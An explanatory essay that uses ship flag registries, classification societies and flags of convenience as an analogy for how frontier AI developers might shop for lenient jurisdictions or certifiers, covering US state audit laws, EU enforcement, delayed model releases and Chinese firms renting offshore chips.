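# Flag shopping and ship classification as a guide to AI certification arbitrage

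## How ships are certified and what certification means for AI

A merchant ship trading between countries carries certificates stating that its hull, machinery, safety equipment and pollution controls meet agreed rules. Governments are responsible for ensuring that the ships they register comply, but private companies called classification societies do much of the inspecting and sign many of the certificates. Their engineers check a ship's plans, watch the yard build it and return to examine it throughout its working life. The shipowner chooses the society and pays its fees. The owner also chooses the country that registers the ship, which need not be one where the owner lives or the ship calls.

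Some American states have begun to build a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Private experts would audit a developer against a safety standard and report or certify the result. In both fields the product is hazardous and moves easily across borders, and much of the harm from a failure falls on people who had no part in making or buying it, such as those on a coast polluted by a broken tanker. For AI, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, a 2026 article from an advocacy group, traces public alarm about frontier models to an OpenAI attack that year on Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. Because the party that pays for the certificate is not the main one to suffer if it is wrong, it has some reason to shop for a certifier,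 or a government, with lax requirements, as shipowners have been able to do for decades.

AI certification only partly resembles ship classification, because AI assessors have no tool as dependable as the ultrasonic gauge that surveyors use to measure the thickness of a steel plate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

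### One tanker's papers

An owner who orders a crude-oil tanker from a foreign shipyard must register it with a flag state, which gives the ship its nationality and whose law governs it at sea. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, describes two kinds of registry in its guide *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*. Closed registries accept only ships tied to the country through ownership or crew, while open registries, now widely used, also accept foreign-owned ships. The owner chooses a registry and pays it. The Global Maritime Forum, an industry body, found in 2024 that flag states often face little or no consequence for failing to enforce the rules, while crews and coastlines bear the risk.

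A ship's class is a classification society's finding that the vessel meets the society's technical rules, and work on it starts well before the ship flies a flag. *Classification societies*, an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), describes the process. IACS members class over 90 per cent of the tonnage in international trade. The society reviews the design plans and sends surveyors to the yard, to the plants that make the steel and engines, and to the sea trials. If the results are satisfactory, it assigns class and a five-year cycle begins, with a survey every year, a fuller one about halfway through, and a renewal survey every fifth year that can take several weeks. A ship with an anniversary on 15 April may have its annual survey at any time from 16 January to 15 July. If the owner misses the last day, class is automatically suspended,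 and if the suspension lasts more than six months, the society withdraws class.

A surveyor may see a ship only once in twelve months, and then checks only samples of its structure. Between visits, the classification society depends on the owner to report damage. IACS therefore says that a class certificate is not a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness, and that overall responsibility stays with the shipowner. A cargo owner or coastal town cannot assume that a ship is safe because it is "in class".

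The classification society's client has also changed. In the second half of the eighteenth century, marine insurers at Lloyd's coffee house in London set up the first grading of ships to judge the vessels that owners asked them to insure. The insurers wanted the grades because they would have to pay for a wreck. Today the builder or owner applies and pays for class, and the insurer relies on the resulting certificate.

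The tanker also needs statutory certificates, which attest compliance with international conventions, as the flag state has adopted them, on matters such as load lines, fire protection and oil pollution. A flag state can authorise the classification society to act as a recognised organisation, which surveys the ship and usually issues the certificate in the state's name. One surveyor can carry out the class and statutory surveys on the same visit, so the two kinds of certificate are easy to confuse. The Indian Ocean MOU's guidance for port inspectors, *Applying Criteria for Recognised Organisations's Responsibility*, calls for a "careful distinction" between them. A class certificate is based on the society's private rules, while a statutory certificate is based on public law and is required for the ship to sail internationally.

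Classification and statutory certification are nonetheless linked. SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, requires a ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society or equivalent national standards. When an IACS member suspends or withdraws a ship's class, it notifies the flag state, which generally then invalidates the statutory certificates for construction and equipment. A private firm's decision under its own rules can therefore leave a ship without legally required certificates within days. The owner also pays for the statutory work, and chooses from the societies that the flag state has authorised. If the certificate proves wrong, the society may have the failure recorded against it, which is a much lighter consequence than paying for the damage. Under the Tokyo MOU's *Criteria for attribution of RO responsibility*, which port authorities in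 the Asia-Pacific region use, inspectors can hold the society responsible for a defect serious enough to detain the ship, provided that the certificate covers the defect and the society carried out the last relevant survey.

The owner also buys insurance, including protection and indemnity cover, which pays claims by third parties such as the victims of a spill. If the ship loses its class, the classification society will tell any underwriter who asks. Good cover places the loss on an insurer that has money and a reason to care about the ship's condition. When cover is inadequate, the loss falls on the public. The Global Maritime Forum points out that coastal states and the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills in member states, may then have to pay for the cleanup. The Funds must pay even when the tanker was carrying sanctioned oil without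 proper insurance.

Finally, the tanker reaches a port, where officers of the port state may inspect its certificates. If the ship's condition does not match them, the officers may detain it until the owner makes repairs, and the owner loses time. This is the first check by someone the owner did not select, and the first by a government whose coast is at risk. The owner can influence this check only by trading elsewhere.

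### The law behind the papers

The legal framework is the United Nations (1982) Convention on the Law of the Sea, or UNCLOS. Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for registering ships. It requires a "genuine link" between state and ship but does not define one. According to IMO, citing a 1999 judgment of the law-of-the-sea tribunal, the purpose of the link is to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively. No binding international rules govern registration itself. States negotiated a convention on registration in 1986, but it needed forty parties with over a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, and only fifteen had joined by March 2020.

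Article 94 sets out a flag state's duties. The state must keep a register, "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships, have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and follow generally accepted international standards. The remedy for neglect is weak. Another state with clear grounds for suspicion may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and, "if appropriate", act. The complaint goes to the same state that neglected the ship because, with few exceptions, a flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over its ships on the high seas.

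The detailed standards come from the IMO, where member states negotiate conventions such as SOLAS. Since 2016, every flag state has also had to undergo an IMO audit every seven years. But the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), on flag state duties, notes that the IMO has no enforcement powers. The Commission can bring proceedings against an EU member state that fails as a flag state, but flag states outside the EU face no such proceedings after a bad audit.

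Flag states delegate ship surveys because many lack the engineers and worldwide presence to survey their own fleets. IMO's *Surveys, Verifications and Certification* explains that the conventions assign inspection to the state's own officers but allow the state to entrust it to nominated surveyors or recognised organisations. IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013) requires the state to assess an organisation before authorising it, to authorise it only for work within its capabilities, and to send the IMO a list of the organisations it uses. A recognised organisation may not depend substantially on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue.

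A flag state remains responsible for the work it delegates to a classification society, because UNCLOS binds states and the society is a contractor acting in the state's name. If delegation also transferred the duty, a government could collect fees for its flag without being responsible for its ships. The European Commission concludes that a flag state must keep inspecting its ships and monitoring the societies that work for it, but acknowledges that EU members do this to varying degrees. Supervision requires enough expertise to judge the delegated work, and a state that delegated because it lacked engineers may not have that expertise.

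### The counterparts in AI

| Shipping | Frontier AI | What the developer would choose or face |
|---|---|---|
| Flag state | Jurisdiction whose law governs the developer | Where to base the company and its training |
| Classification society | Private certifier | Whom to hire, and for how wide an audit |
| Recognised organisation | Independent verification organisation (IVO), a certifier with a government licence or approval | Which approved body to use |
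| Port state | Country of sale | Which markets to enter, and their checks |

The flag row fits least well. Article 92 of UNCLOS requires a ship to sail under one flag only, but no treaty gives an AI developer or model a single nationality. A developer can answer to California, Illinois and the European Union at once. But it can still choose among regimes that differ. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty address the same subjects in similar terms but diverge in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and Korea use a property of the model itself, with a numerical trigger, so a model covered in one place may not be covered in another. The study does not rank the twenty from weak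 to strong, but a developer looking for the easiest regime only needs to estimate how burdensome each would be for it.

AI certification is mostly new or not yet in force. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025 and was still choosing how to implement it a year later. According to the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the bills, states moved towards outside audits in 2026. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of frontier developers. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. California has ordered work on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and created a register of AI auditors, and only those on the register may sell audits. The state's certification of verifiers is due by 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan,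 2026).

The closest AI equivalent of a recognised organisation is still a proposal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would have a government commission license private bodies, audit them periodically and renew their licences. Developers who opted in to certification by one of these bodies would gain a safe harbour, meaning legal protection in return for compliance, and the body could revoke that protection. The scheme would combine a tanker's class and statutory certificates. The private body would write the standard, as a society does for class, and its certificate would have legal effect, as a statutory certificate does. But a developer who disliked every licensed body could decline certification and forgo only the safe harbour, while a shipowner cannot trade lawfully without statutory certificates.

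Buyers probably would not make up for that. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification as a layer beside regulation and technical standards, concedes that many purchases still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. A tanker's certificates matter because ports and insurers act on them, and AI certificates will need somebody to act on them too.

The payment problem already exists in AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, the evaluation group METR investigated using computing credits that OpenAI paid for. Stan puts the cost of the tokens (the units in which developers bill for model use) at $400,000. The funding did not necessarily bias the findings, and an outside investigator may have no other way to afford the work. But the party under inspection still funded the inspector, as when a shipowner pays for a ship's classification.

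### Three forms of certification arbitrage

Certification arbitrage means choosing a jurisdiction or certifier because its requirements are the least demanding, while keeping the benefits of a certificate. A certificate gives a tanker access to ports, insurance and cargoes, and it would give an AI developer legal protection, permission to sell and the confidence of customers. Many shipowners choose a flag or society for other reasons, such as a registry that can be reached at night or a society with an office near the shipyard, and those choices are not arbitrage.

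A shipowner can look for a lenient authority by registering in a state that enforces little, or by changing flags when the current state begins to enforce its rules. An AI developer would do the same by moving its headquarters or training to a place with weaker law, or by launching first where no rule applies. The certificate is genuine and the state behind it has accepted a duty, so other governments can put pressure on that state.

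Developers can choose a lenient certifier even when they are all under the same law. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which large AI companies undertook to bring in outside assessors, leaves room for this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. An evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope can issue a favourable report that contains no false statements. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system of assessment could protect AI companies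 more than it protects people.

Operating with false papers, or none, stretches the definition of certification arbitrage, since an owner without a valid certificate keeps its benefits only as long as nobody checks. IMO describes ships that keep flying a flag after their registration has ended, bogus registries with convincing websites, and crews who falsify the signal that identifies a ship to others. In 2017 the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that about 73 vessels were using its flag fraudulently. The AI equivalents would be a developer who advertises an audit that never took place, or who releases a model with no audit where the law requires one. Better rules for registries and certifiers do little to stop this, because no registry or certifier took part. Ports and, at sea, navies have to catch these ships. Article 110 of UNCLOS allows a warship to board a foreign vessel on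 reasonable suspicion that it has no nationality.

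## How shipowners choose a flag

Most owners who register a ship abroad do so lawfully, with the agreement of the country's government. The flag determines which tax, labour and company law applies, so an owner can change a ship's running costs without changing the ship, its route or its cargo. *States, Ships, and Secondary Registers* (Bemfeld 2007), a thesis on how the traditional maritime states responded to owners leaving their registers, describes the move as a logical step for owners under competitive pressure, because open registries offered lower fees and lighter rules.

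### What a foreign flag is worth

An open registry usually charges by the ship's size and doesn't tax the ship's profits, while a company that registers at home may owe ordinary tax on what the ship earns. *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states*, a 2025 editorial in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, singles out this tax advantage. The newspaper supports owners' freedom to choose a flag.

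The other large saving is on crew. Traditional maritime states have often required some or all of a ship's seafarers to be their own nationals, paid at home wages, while an open registry lets the owner hire from anywhere. American law is among the strictest on this, so the American figures mark the upper end of the saving. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that a ship cost about $6.2 million to $6.5 million more a year to run under the American flag than under a foreign one, up from about $4.8 million in 2009 and 2010. The estimate came from the US Maritime Administration, which subsidises some American-flagged ships to offset the gap. An owner leaving a European register that already admits foreign crews saves much less.

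Unions have won back a little of this. According to Lloyd's List, owners pay $250 a year per seafarer into a union-run welfare fund. That is $5,000 for a crew of twenty, far too little to affect the choice of flag.

A classification society surveys a ship under almost any flag, but flag states differ in how much they add through their own inspectors, accident investigations and willingness to strike a ship off the register. Lighter inspection matters less to the owner of a sound ship than to the owner of a worn one, who has more repairs to put off and so gains most from a state that adds nothing.

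Some states have also offered shipowners secrecy. *Real and Present Danger*, Gianni's 2008 report for the conservation group WWF and the International Transport Workers' Federation, found that owners could conceal their identity easily and legally, and that some registers advertised this. After the Maltese-flagged tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, nobody could trace the owner, who eventually came forward voluntarily. Secrecy protects owners from fines and lawsuits, and leaves the coastal state to deal with the damage.

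Large registers say they no longer work like this. In *Marshall Islands’ call for operation against ‘flag of convenience states’*, Bill Gallagher, president of the company that runs the Marshall Islands register, says the register knows the true owner of every ship on its books and that lenders insist on knowing too. He may well be right, but this only partly answers Gianni, because a register can know who owns a ship without telling the country where the ship runs aground.

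### From Panama to the second registers

American owners began using foreign flags in significant numbers in the 1920s. In 1922 the owners of two passenger liners, *Reliance* and *Resolute*, moved them to Panama's register so that they could go on serving alcohol, which Prohibition had banned on American ships. Others followed to escape American wages and labour rules. Between 1939 and 1941, when neutrality law kept American ships from carrying supplies to countries at war, the US government let owners transfer ships to Panama's register so that they could deliver those supplies.

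Liberia opened its register in 1948, at the prompting of Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State. An American company founded that year, now called International Registries Inc (IRI), ran it. The ITF launched its campaign against flags of convenience the same year, but open registries kept growing. According to Gianni, their share of the world's merchant fleet rose from about 4 per cent in the 1950s to more than 30 per cent by the mid-1980s.

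By then the traditional states were losing so many ships that several created second registers, with looser rules than their national ones. Some belonged to the parent state and others to self-governing territories such as the Isle of Man, whose register Bemfeld studied in detail. Norway's second register let owners avoid the nationality requirements that made a Norwegian crew expensive. Denmark created one too, and Bemfeld quotes a 1992 newspaper report crediting it with persuading Danish owners that shipping had a future in the country.

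Norway and Denmark accepted weaker labour rules to keep the jobs, management offices and some of the control that would otherwise have gone with the ships. The unions saw less difference between such registers and flags of convenience. Gianni reproduces the ITF's 2008 list of 33 flags of convenience, which includes the French and German international registers as well as Panama and Liberia. Bemfeld compared port detention rates for ships on national and second registers, and concluded from the study as a whole that an offshore register does not necessarily mean deregulation.

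### Who flies which flag now

Statisticians measure fleets in deadweight tons (dwt), the weight that ships can carry, or in gross tons, a measure of their internal volume. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) lists the deadweight of each flag on 1 January 2026 in *Maritime and other transport*. The shares below are based on UNCTAD's world total of 2.53 billion dwt, as reported in *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026). The gross tonnage for September comes from the shipping data firm Clarksons Research, as reported in allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026).

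| Flag | Million dwt, 1 January 2026 | Share of world dwt | Million gross tons, 1 September 2026 | Change in gross tons since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 17.7% | 317.4 | +8.7% |
| Panama | 350 | 13.8% | 196.0 | −15% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 12.6% | 212.7 | +8.7% |

Singapore and Hong Kong come next, and the five registries together account for 58 per cent of the world's carrying capacity. The largest owners are based elsewhere, with Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies together owning about two fifths of the world's tonnage.

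The share of the world fleet under open registries depends on which registries one counts. Lloyd's List puts it at around three quarters, while *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping research institute ISL, counts only the ten largest and gives 55 per cent.

Panama's registry has declined this year for reasons that had little to do with its fees. It was the world's largest for three decades until Liberia's passed it in 2023. Last year Panama's maritime authority stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, to distance the flag from ships that carry sanctioned oil. In January 2026, Panama's Supreme Court cancelled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two canal ports, and Chinese port inspectors began detaining far more Panamanian ships. allAfrica reports that some Chinese leasing companies would finance new vessels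 only if the owner left the Panamanian flag. For those ships, the lender in effect chose the flag, to avoid delays in Chinese ports.

### Registers run as businesses

IRI, an American company, managed Liberia's register until 2000. Civil war had broken out in Liberia by then, and IRI handed the register over to another American company, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry, which still runs it under the oversight of Liberia's maritime authority. IRI kept the Marshall Islands register, which it runs from Virginia with about 500 employees and 28 offices around the world.

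Fees pay for all this, and the state's share is small. allAfrica cites an estimate of about $30 million for Liberia's maritime revenue in 2026, or roughly $4,900 for each of the 6,167 ships on its register. Owners pay more than that because the company must also cover its costs and make a profit, but the total is tiny compared with the millions that an American owner can save. A government can therefore profit from selling its flag at a price that is negligible to the owner, while the traditional state loses far more in tax and wages than the new one gains. Lloyd's List doubts that the host countries benefit much and suspects that most of the money from the weaker registers ends up in private bank accounts.

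Register companies are paid per ship, which rewards growth, and they do not pay for the damage if one of their ships breaks up and spills oil. But large companies can lose business by taking bad ships. Port inspectors judge a flag partly by its record, so a few neglected vessels can mean more inspections for the flag's other ships, and owners of new ships can leave. *Big Three*, Hogue's 2026 article in the trade magazine *The Maritime Executive*, describes the three leaders competing on their standing with port authorities, which matters to charterers, banks and insurers. Liberia's ships average 12.6 years old, compared with 19.5 for Panama's, and Liberia has taken 28 per cent of all newly built tonnage over the past two years.

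Many owners hold their ship through a company incorporated in the same country as the flag, which gives the register company another strong sanction. IRI, for example, can dissolve a Marshall Islands company, which legally means immediate liquidation. Since 2021, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands have worked together in an association whose members warn one another about problem ships leaving their registers. These warnings make it harder for a bad ship to move among the three, but the ship can still go to a smaller register that needs the business.

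In 2018 Gabon authorised a company based in the United Arab Emirates to operate its register. By 2024 the register was growing faster by tonnage than any other, because it was taking in the shadow fleet, the mostly old tankers that carry sanctioned oil. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025. The Comoros, which had attracted similar ships, took the issuing of certificates back from private operators. Private management cannot explain the difference between Gabon and the Marshall Islands, since both registers were privately run. They have different customers, and a tanker carrying sanctioned oil does not need the approval of Western banks and ports that a new container ship needs.

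### Why international law did not stop it

Lawyers have argued for seventy years over whether a state may refuse to recognise a ship's flag if it finds no "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission completed a draft that made the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality. In 1958 the conference that turned the draft into a treaty, the Convention on the High Seas, kept the link but dropped the words about recognition. Nobody had managed to define the link, because states' rules on registration differed too much.

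Two years later the question reached the International Court of Justice indirectly. The founding convention of the IMO, then called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization, reserved at least eight of the fourteen seats on its Maritime Safety Committee for "the largest ship-owning nations". In the first election, in 1959, the member states passed over Liberia and Panama, although their registered fleets ranked third and eighth in the world. Opponents argued that foreigners owned the ships and that the genuine link was missing. In its advisory opinion of 1960 the court held, by nine votes to five, that the phrase referred to registered tonnage. It found no need to examine the genuine link. After the opinion, open registries could claim seats on the body that writes safety rules on the basis of foreign-owned ships.

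UNCLOS left the link undefined in 1982, and a UN conference tried to define it in 1986. The resulting convention on registration would have required a flag state to ensure that its own nationals had a share in either the ownership or the crewing of its ships. The convention never attracted the parties and tonnage it needed to take effect. Open registries had an obvious reason to stay out. The traditional maritime states still had enough ships in 1986 to meet the tonnage requirement without them, but several were then designing second registers to attract owners by freeing them from crew nationality rules.

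The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea settled in 1999, in *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, that the genuine link gives other states no test for challenging a ship's registration. Guinea had arrested a tanker that was refuelling fishing boats off its coast. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Guinea argued that it need not recognise that nationality because Saint Vincent had no jurisdiction over the ship's owner or operator. In rejecting this argument, the judges relied partly on the words dropped in 1958, and also on the remedy that UNCLOS does provide, which is a report to the flag state.

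The tribunal ruled the same way in the *Virginia G* case of 2014. Guinea-Bissau had seized a Panamanian-flagged tanker, also for refuelling fishing boats, and disputed that the ship had a genuine link with Panama. The tribunal held that a state need not establish a genuine link before granting a ship its nationality. Once it registers the ship, the state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over it, and the tribunal saw no evidence that Panama had failed to do so.

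There is a good practical case for these rulings. If Guinea had won, any coastal state in a dispute with a foreign ship could have declared the ship's nationality void, and most of the world's tonnage would have been vulnerable. A state can also supervise ships well without owning many. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are small and own few ships, but both run respected registers. The rulings are much less convincing where a state can control its ships and chooses not to. Some lawyers now argue that a government that knowingly shelters the shadow fleet should lose the right to stop other states from enforcing the law on its ships.

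Governments have so far preferred guidance to binding rules. CNSS's *Cracking Down on Maritime Fraud and Flag Abuse!* (2026) reports that the IMO has adopted its first global guidelines on ship registration. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) had described the draft guidelines as non-mandatory.

### Testing the race to the bottom

In a "race to the bottom", countries compete for registration fees by lowering their standards, and the others must follow or lose their fleets. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025), an order from the US agency that regulates ocean shipping, takes this view. The Commission argued that countries that register ships with little oversight collect the fees and save on inspections, and that responsible owners then have to compete with ships that cost less to run.

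The unions' evidence is strongest on the worst registers. Gianni found that the same open registries kept appearing on lists of poor performers, and that ships under flags of convenience dominated the records of substandard shipping, pollution and mistreated crews. Lloyd's List found in 2025 that the flags with the worst records for abandoned seafarers were Tanzania, Cameroon, the Comoros, Palau, and St Kitts and Nevis. Four of the five had joined the convention that requires them to make sure money is available for an abandoned crew's wages, food and journey home.

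Registers like these have not taken over the world's fleet, though, as they should have if laxity alone attracted owners. In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre (2006) argues that lower standards save money, but states, international organisations and unions can together shut low-standard ships out of the benefits of global trade, for instance through port inspections, labour boycotts and trade restrictions. Once that exclusion costs more than the savings, an open registry has to raise its standards to keep its customers. Traditional states meanwhile lower theirs somewhat through second registers, and DeSombre calls the result a race to the middle.

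*Racing to the Top . . . at Last* (Barrows 2009), a study of safety regulation in shipping, goes further and describes an upward race that was slow to start. The two accounts can be reconciled because Barrows deals with safety, while DeSombre also covers labour and environmental rules. Safety at the large open registries has risen under pressure from ports, but their shipowners can still hire cheaper foreign crews, a right that the second registers copied.

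Recent scores support the view that safety has improved. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025/2026* (2026) rates flag states on 19 criteria, including their record in port inspections and the conventions they have ratified. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan. The chamber represents shipowners, who have an interest in their flags looking respectable, and a state can ratify a convention without enforcing it. But Hogue also cites a stricter assessor, the US Coast Guard, which has given the Marshall Islands its QUALSHIP 21 quality status for 22 years in a row, a record no other register has matched.

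States with second registers can still rank among the best-performing flags. The Danish Maritime Authority's *Denmark Maintains Top Position Among the World’s Best-Performing Flag States* (2026) reports that only ten flags, including Denmark's, earned a positive mark on every criterion.

Panama's recent experience is a reason to be cautious about such scores. Its position on the Paris MoU's list of well-performing flags worsened in 2026 and has since recovered. Hogue attributes the decline to the surge in Chinese inspections and the recovery to tighter screening and better flag inspections. When governments use detentions to settle a dispute over ports, a flag's detention record is a less reliable measure of its ships' safety.

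The evidence fits a divided market better than a single race to the top or the bottom. Owners who need mainstream ports, lenders and insurers have gathered under a few large flags whose safety records are close to those of the traditional maritime states. Owners who can do without those services register with whichever small flag will still accept the ship, and competition among these flags drives standards down.

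### The American inquiry

In May 2025, the Federal Maritime Commission opened an investigation into whether foreign flagging practices harm American trade and which practices are good. The then chairman argued in *Statement of Chairman Louis E. Sola on FMC Investigation* that unscrupulous owners seek refuge in registries that care little about compliance. MarineLink's *ITF Backs US Investigation into Flags of Convenience, Calls for Industry-Wide Accountability* (2025) reports union support for the investigation. Lloyd's List suspected a protectionist motive but thought the agency had reached the right conclusions.

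The examples in the Commission's order are weaker than its theory. It cites the container ship *Dali*, which lost power and brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024. It describes the ship as registered in the Marshall Islands and flagged in Singapore, although a ship may sail under only one flag. It also cites a near miss by a ship under Malta's flag. All three states have at most one negative mark in the shipowners' table, and the Commission identifies no lapse by any of them that led to the *Dali*'s loss of power.

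The public had until 20 August 2025 to comment, and a law firm's briefing, Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025), counted about 40 submissions. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings since. Meanwhile, it has sided with Panama, the third-largest open registry. Marvin (2026), a former managing director of the agency, reports in *Lucy Marvin's Maritime Musings* that its present chair, Laura DiBella, considers China's detentions "intended to punish Panama" and has raised the possibility of measures against Chinese-controlled carriers.

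The Commission can do more than publish a report. After a separate investigation found that Spain had denied its ports to American-flagged vessels, the Commission proposed a fee of $200,000 a voyage on Spanish-flagged ships, according to MarineLink's *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026). A ship that called at an American port once a month would pay $2.4 million a year. At that rate, a similar fee on an open registry's ships would offset more than a third of what an American owner saves by leaving the American flag, and probably more than many European owners save by leaving theirs.

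## How AI developers could choose a jurisdiction

AI developers have no equivalent of a ship register to join, so the closest thing they have to a flag is their legal seat, the country where they are incorporated and headquartered. But a developer may train a model in a second country, run it in a third and sell it in dozens more, and each of those countries can apply its own law to what happens there. A developer looking for lenient rules could therefore move its legal seat, its training or the running of its models separately.

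### What a developer can move

The costs below are rough judgements, not published figures.

| What moves | Cost of moving it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Small on paper, large if the headquarters moves too | Country of incorporation and of headquarters |
| Staff | Large | Country where they work |
| Training runs | Very large for a developer that builds its own data centre, moderate for one that rents | Data centre's country, its operator's home country and the country that controls chip exports |
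| Internal use | Small once the model exists | Country where the developer runs and uses the model, and possibly others |
| Hosting for customers | Small | Data centre's country and its operator's home country |
| Release | Almost nothing, apart from lost sales | Country of sale |

A company can change its place of incorporation with paperwork, much as an owner changes a ship's flag. But incorporation mostly governs relations between shareholders and directors, and has little effect on which government can question the managers or search the offices. To change that, the company has to move its headquarters, and its researchers have to agree to move too. A shipowner who reflags can hire a new crew from almost anywhere, but a developer that loses half its senior researchers in a move loses much of its ability to do frontier work. Its competitors would be eager to hire the researchers who left.

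Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that advanced model development and large-scale computing are still concentrated in a small number of countries, so a developer has few to choose from. A developer that rents computing power can move more easily than one that has built its own data centre, because it can sign its next contract in another country.

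A finished model is much easier to move, because it is a file of numbers, called weights, that a developer can copy to a rented server abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, included a control on the weights of certain advanced models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced the framework, and BIS removed the control on weights in November 2026.

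The place of release is the easiest of all to change, since a developer can block users in one country and serve everyone else. But to serve those users, it has to accept their country's law. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and moving a developer's seat out of Europe would not remove that exposure.

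### Models withheld from Europe

Developers have already chosen to release some models late, or not at all, in some jurisdictions. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), who reported the results for the legal news service MLex, 11 per cent of the models (roughly 41) reached the EU late or never, compared with 7 per cent (roughly 26) for the United Kingdom.

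Europeans have had to wait for some of the best-known AI products. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had launched globally in December 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK. In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta's chatbot for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram had reached the EU 18 months after its US launch. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, reached the EU nine months after their US launch, and at first only eight member states had them.

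Most of the regulatory delays in the study came from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which applies to AI companies because they train on and process personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. The British figure fits this, because Britain kept its own version of the privacy law after leaving the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act. But the data end in May 2026, three months before the Commission's enforcement powers over models began, and the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers.

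The companies' motives are harder to establish. CEPA, a policy institute that works on transatlantic relations, reported that many European policymakers believed the companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. Both explanations can be true of the same delay. Legal doubt about the privacy law is a good reason to wait, but a company that dislikes the law has little reason to resolve that doubt quickly.

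A developer that withholds a model from Europe gives up its European customers, while a shipowner with a lenient flag can still deliver cargo to strict countries, at least until a port inspector objects. Withholding a model therefore differs from certification arbitrage in shipping. It is more like sending an old tanker only to ports that rarely inspect, which protects the strict ports but leaves other countries with whatever risk the ship carries.

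### Chinese developers and rented chips

The largest documented move involves training. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere and use them over the internet. According to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the risks to Chinese companies using computing power in Southeast Asia, this was mostly lawful because American export rules applied to the physical chip. If a Malaysian data centre bought its chips properly and kept them, a customer in Beijing who only submitted computing jobs had exported nothing. The exceptions were customers on US sanctions lists, customers who hid their ownership behind shell companies, and anyone who shipped the chips on to China.

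Data-centre staff told the magazine *Caijing*, whose reporting Wallstreetcn carried, that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training their models in Southeast Asia and using chips in China for the lighter work of answering users' requests. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Chinese renters accounted for only part of that demand.

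On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Beijing developer Moonshot of training on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around US export controls. Washington then moved to restrict this kind of offshore use. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report of 12 November, found that some companies were contacting overseas operators to reserve capacity before any new restriction. The House had already passed a bill to regulate remote access in January, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not taken it up.

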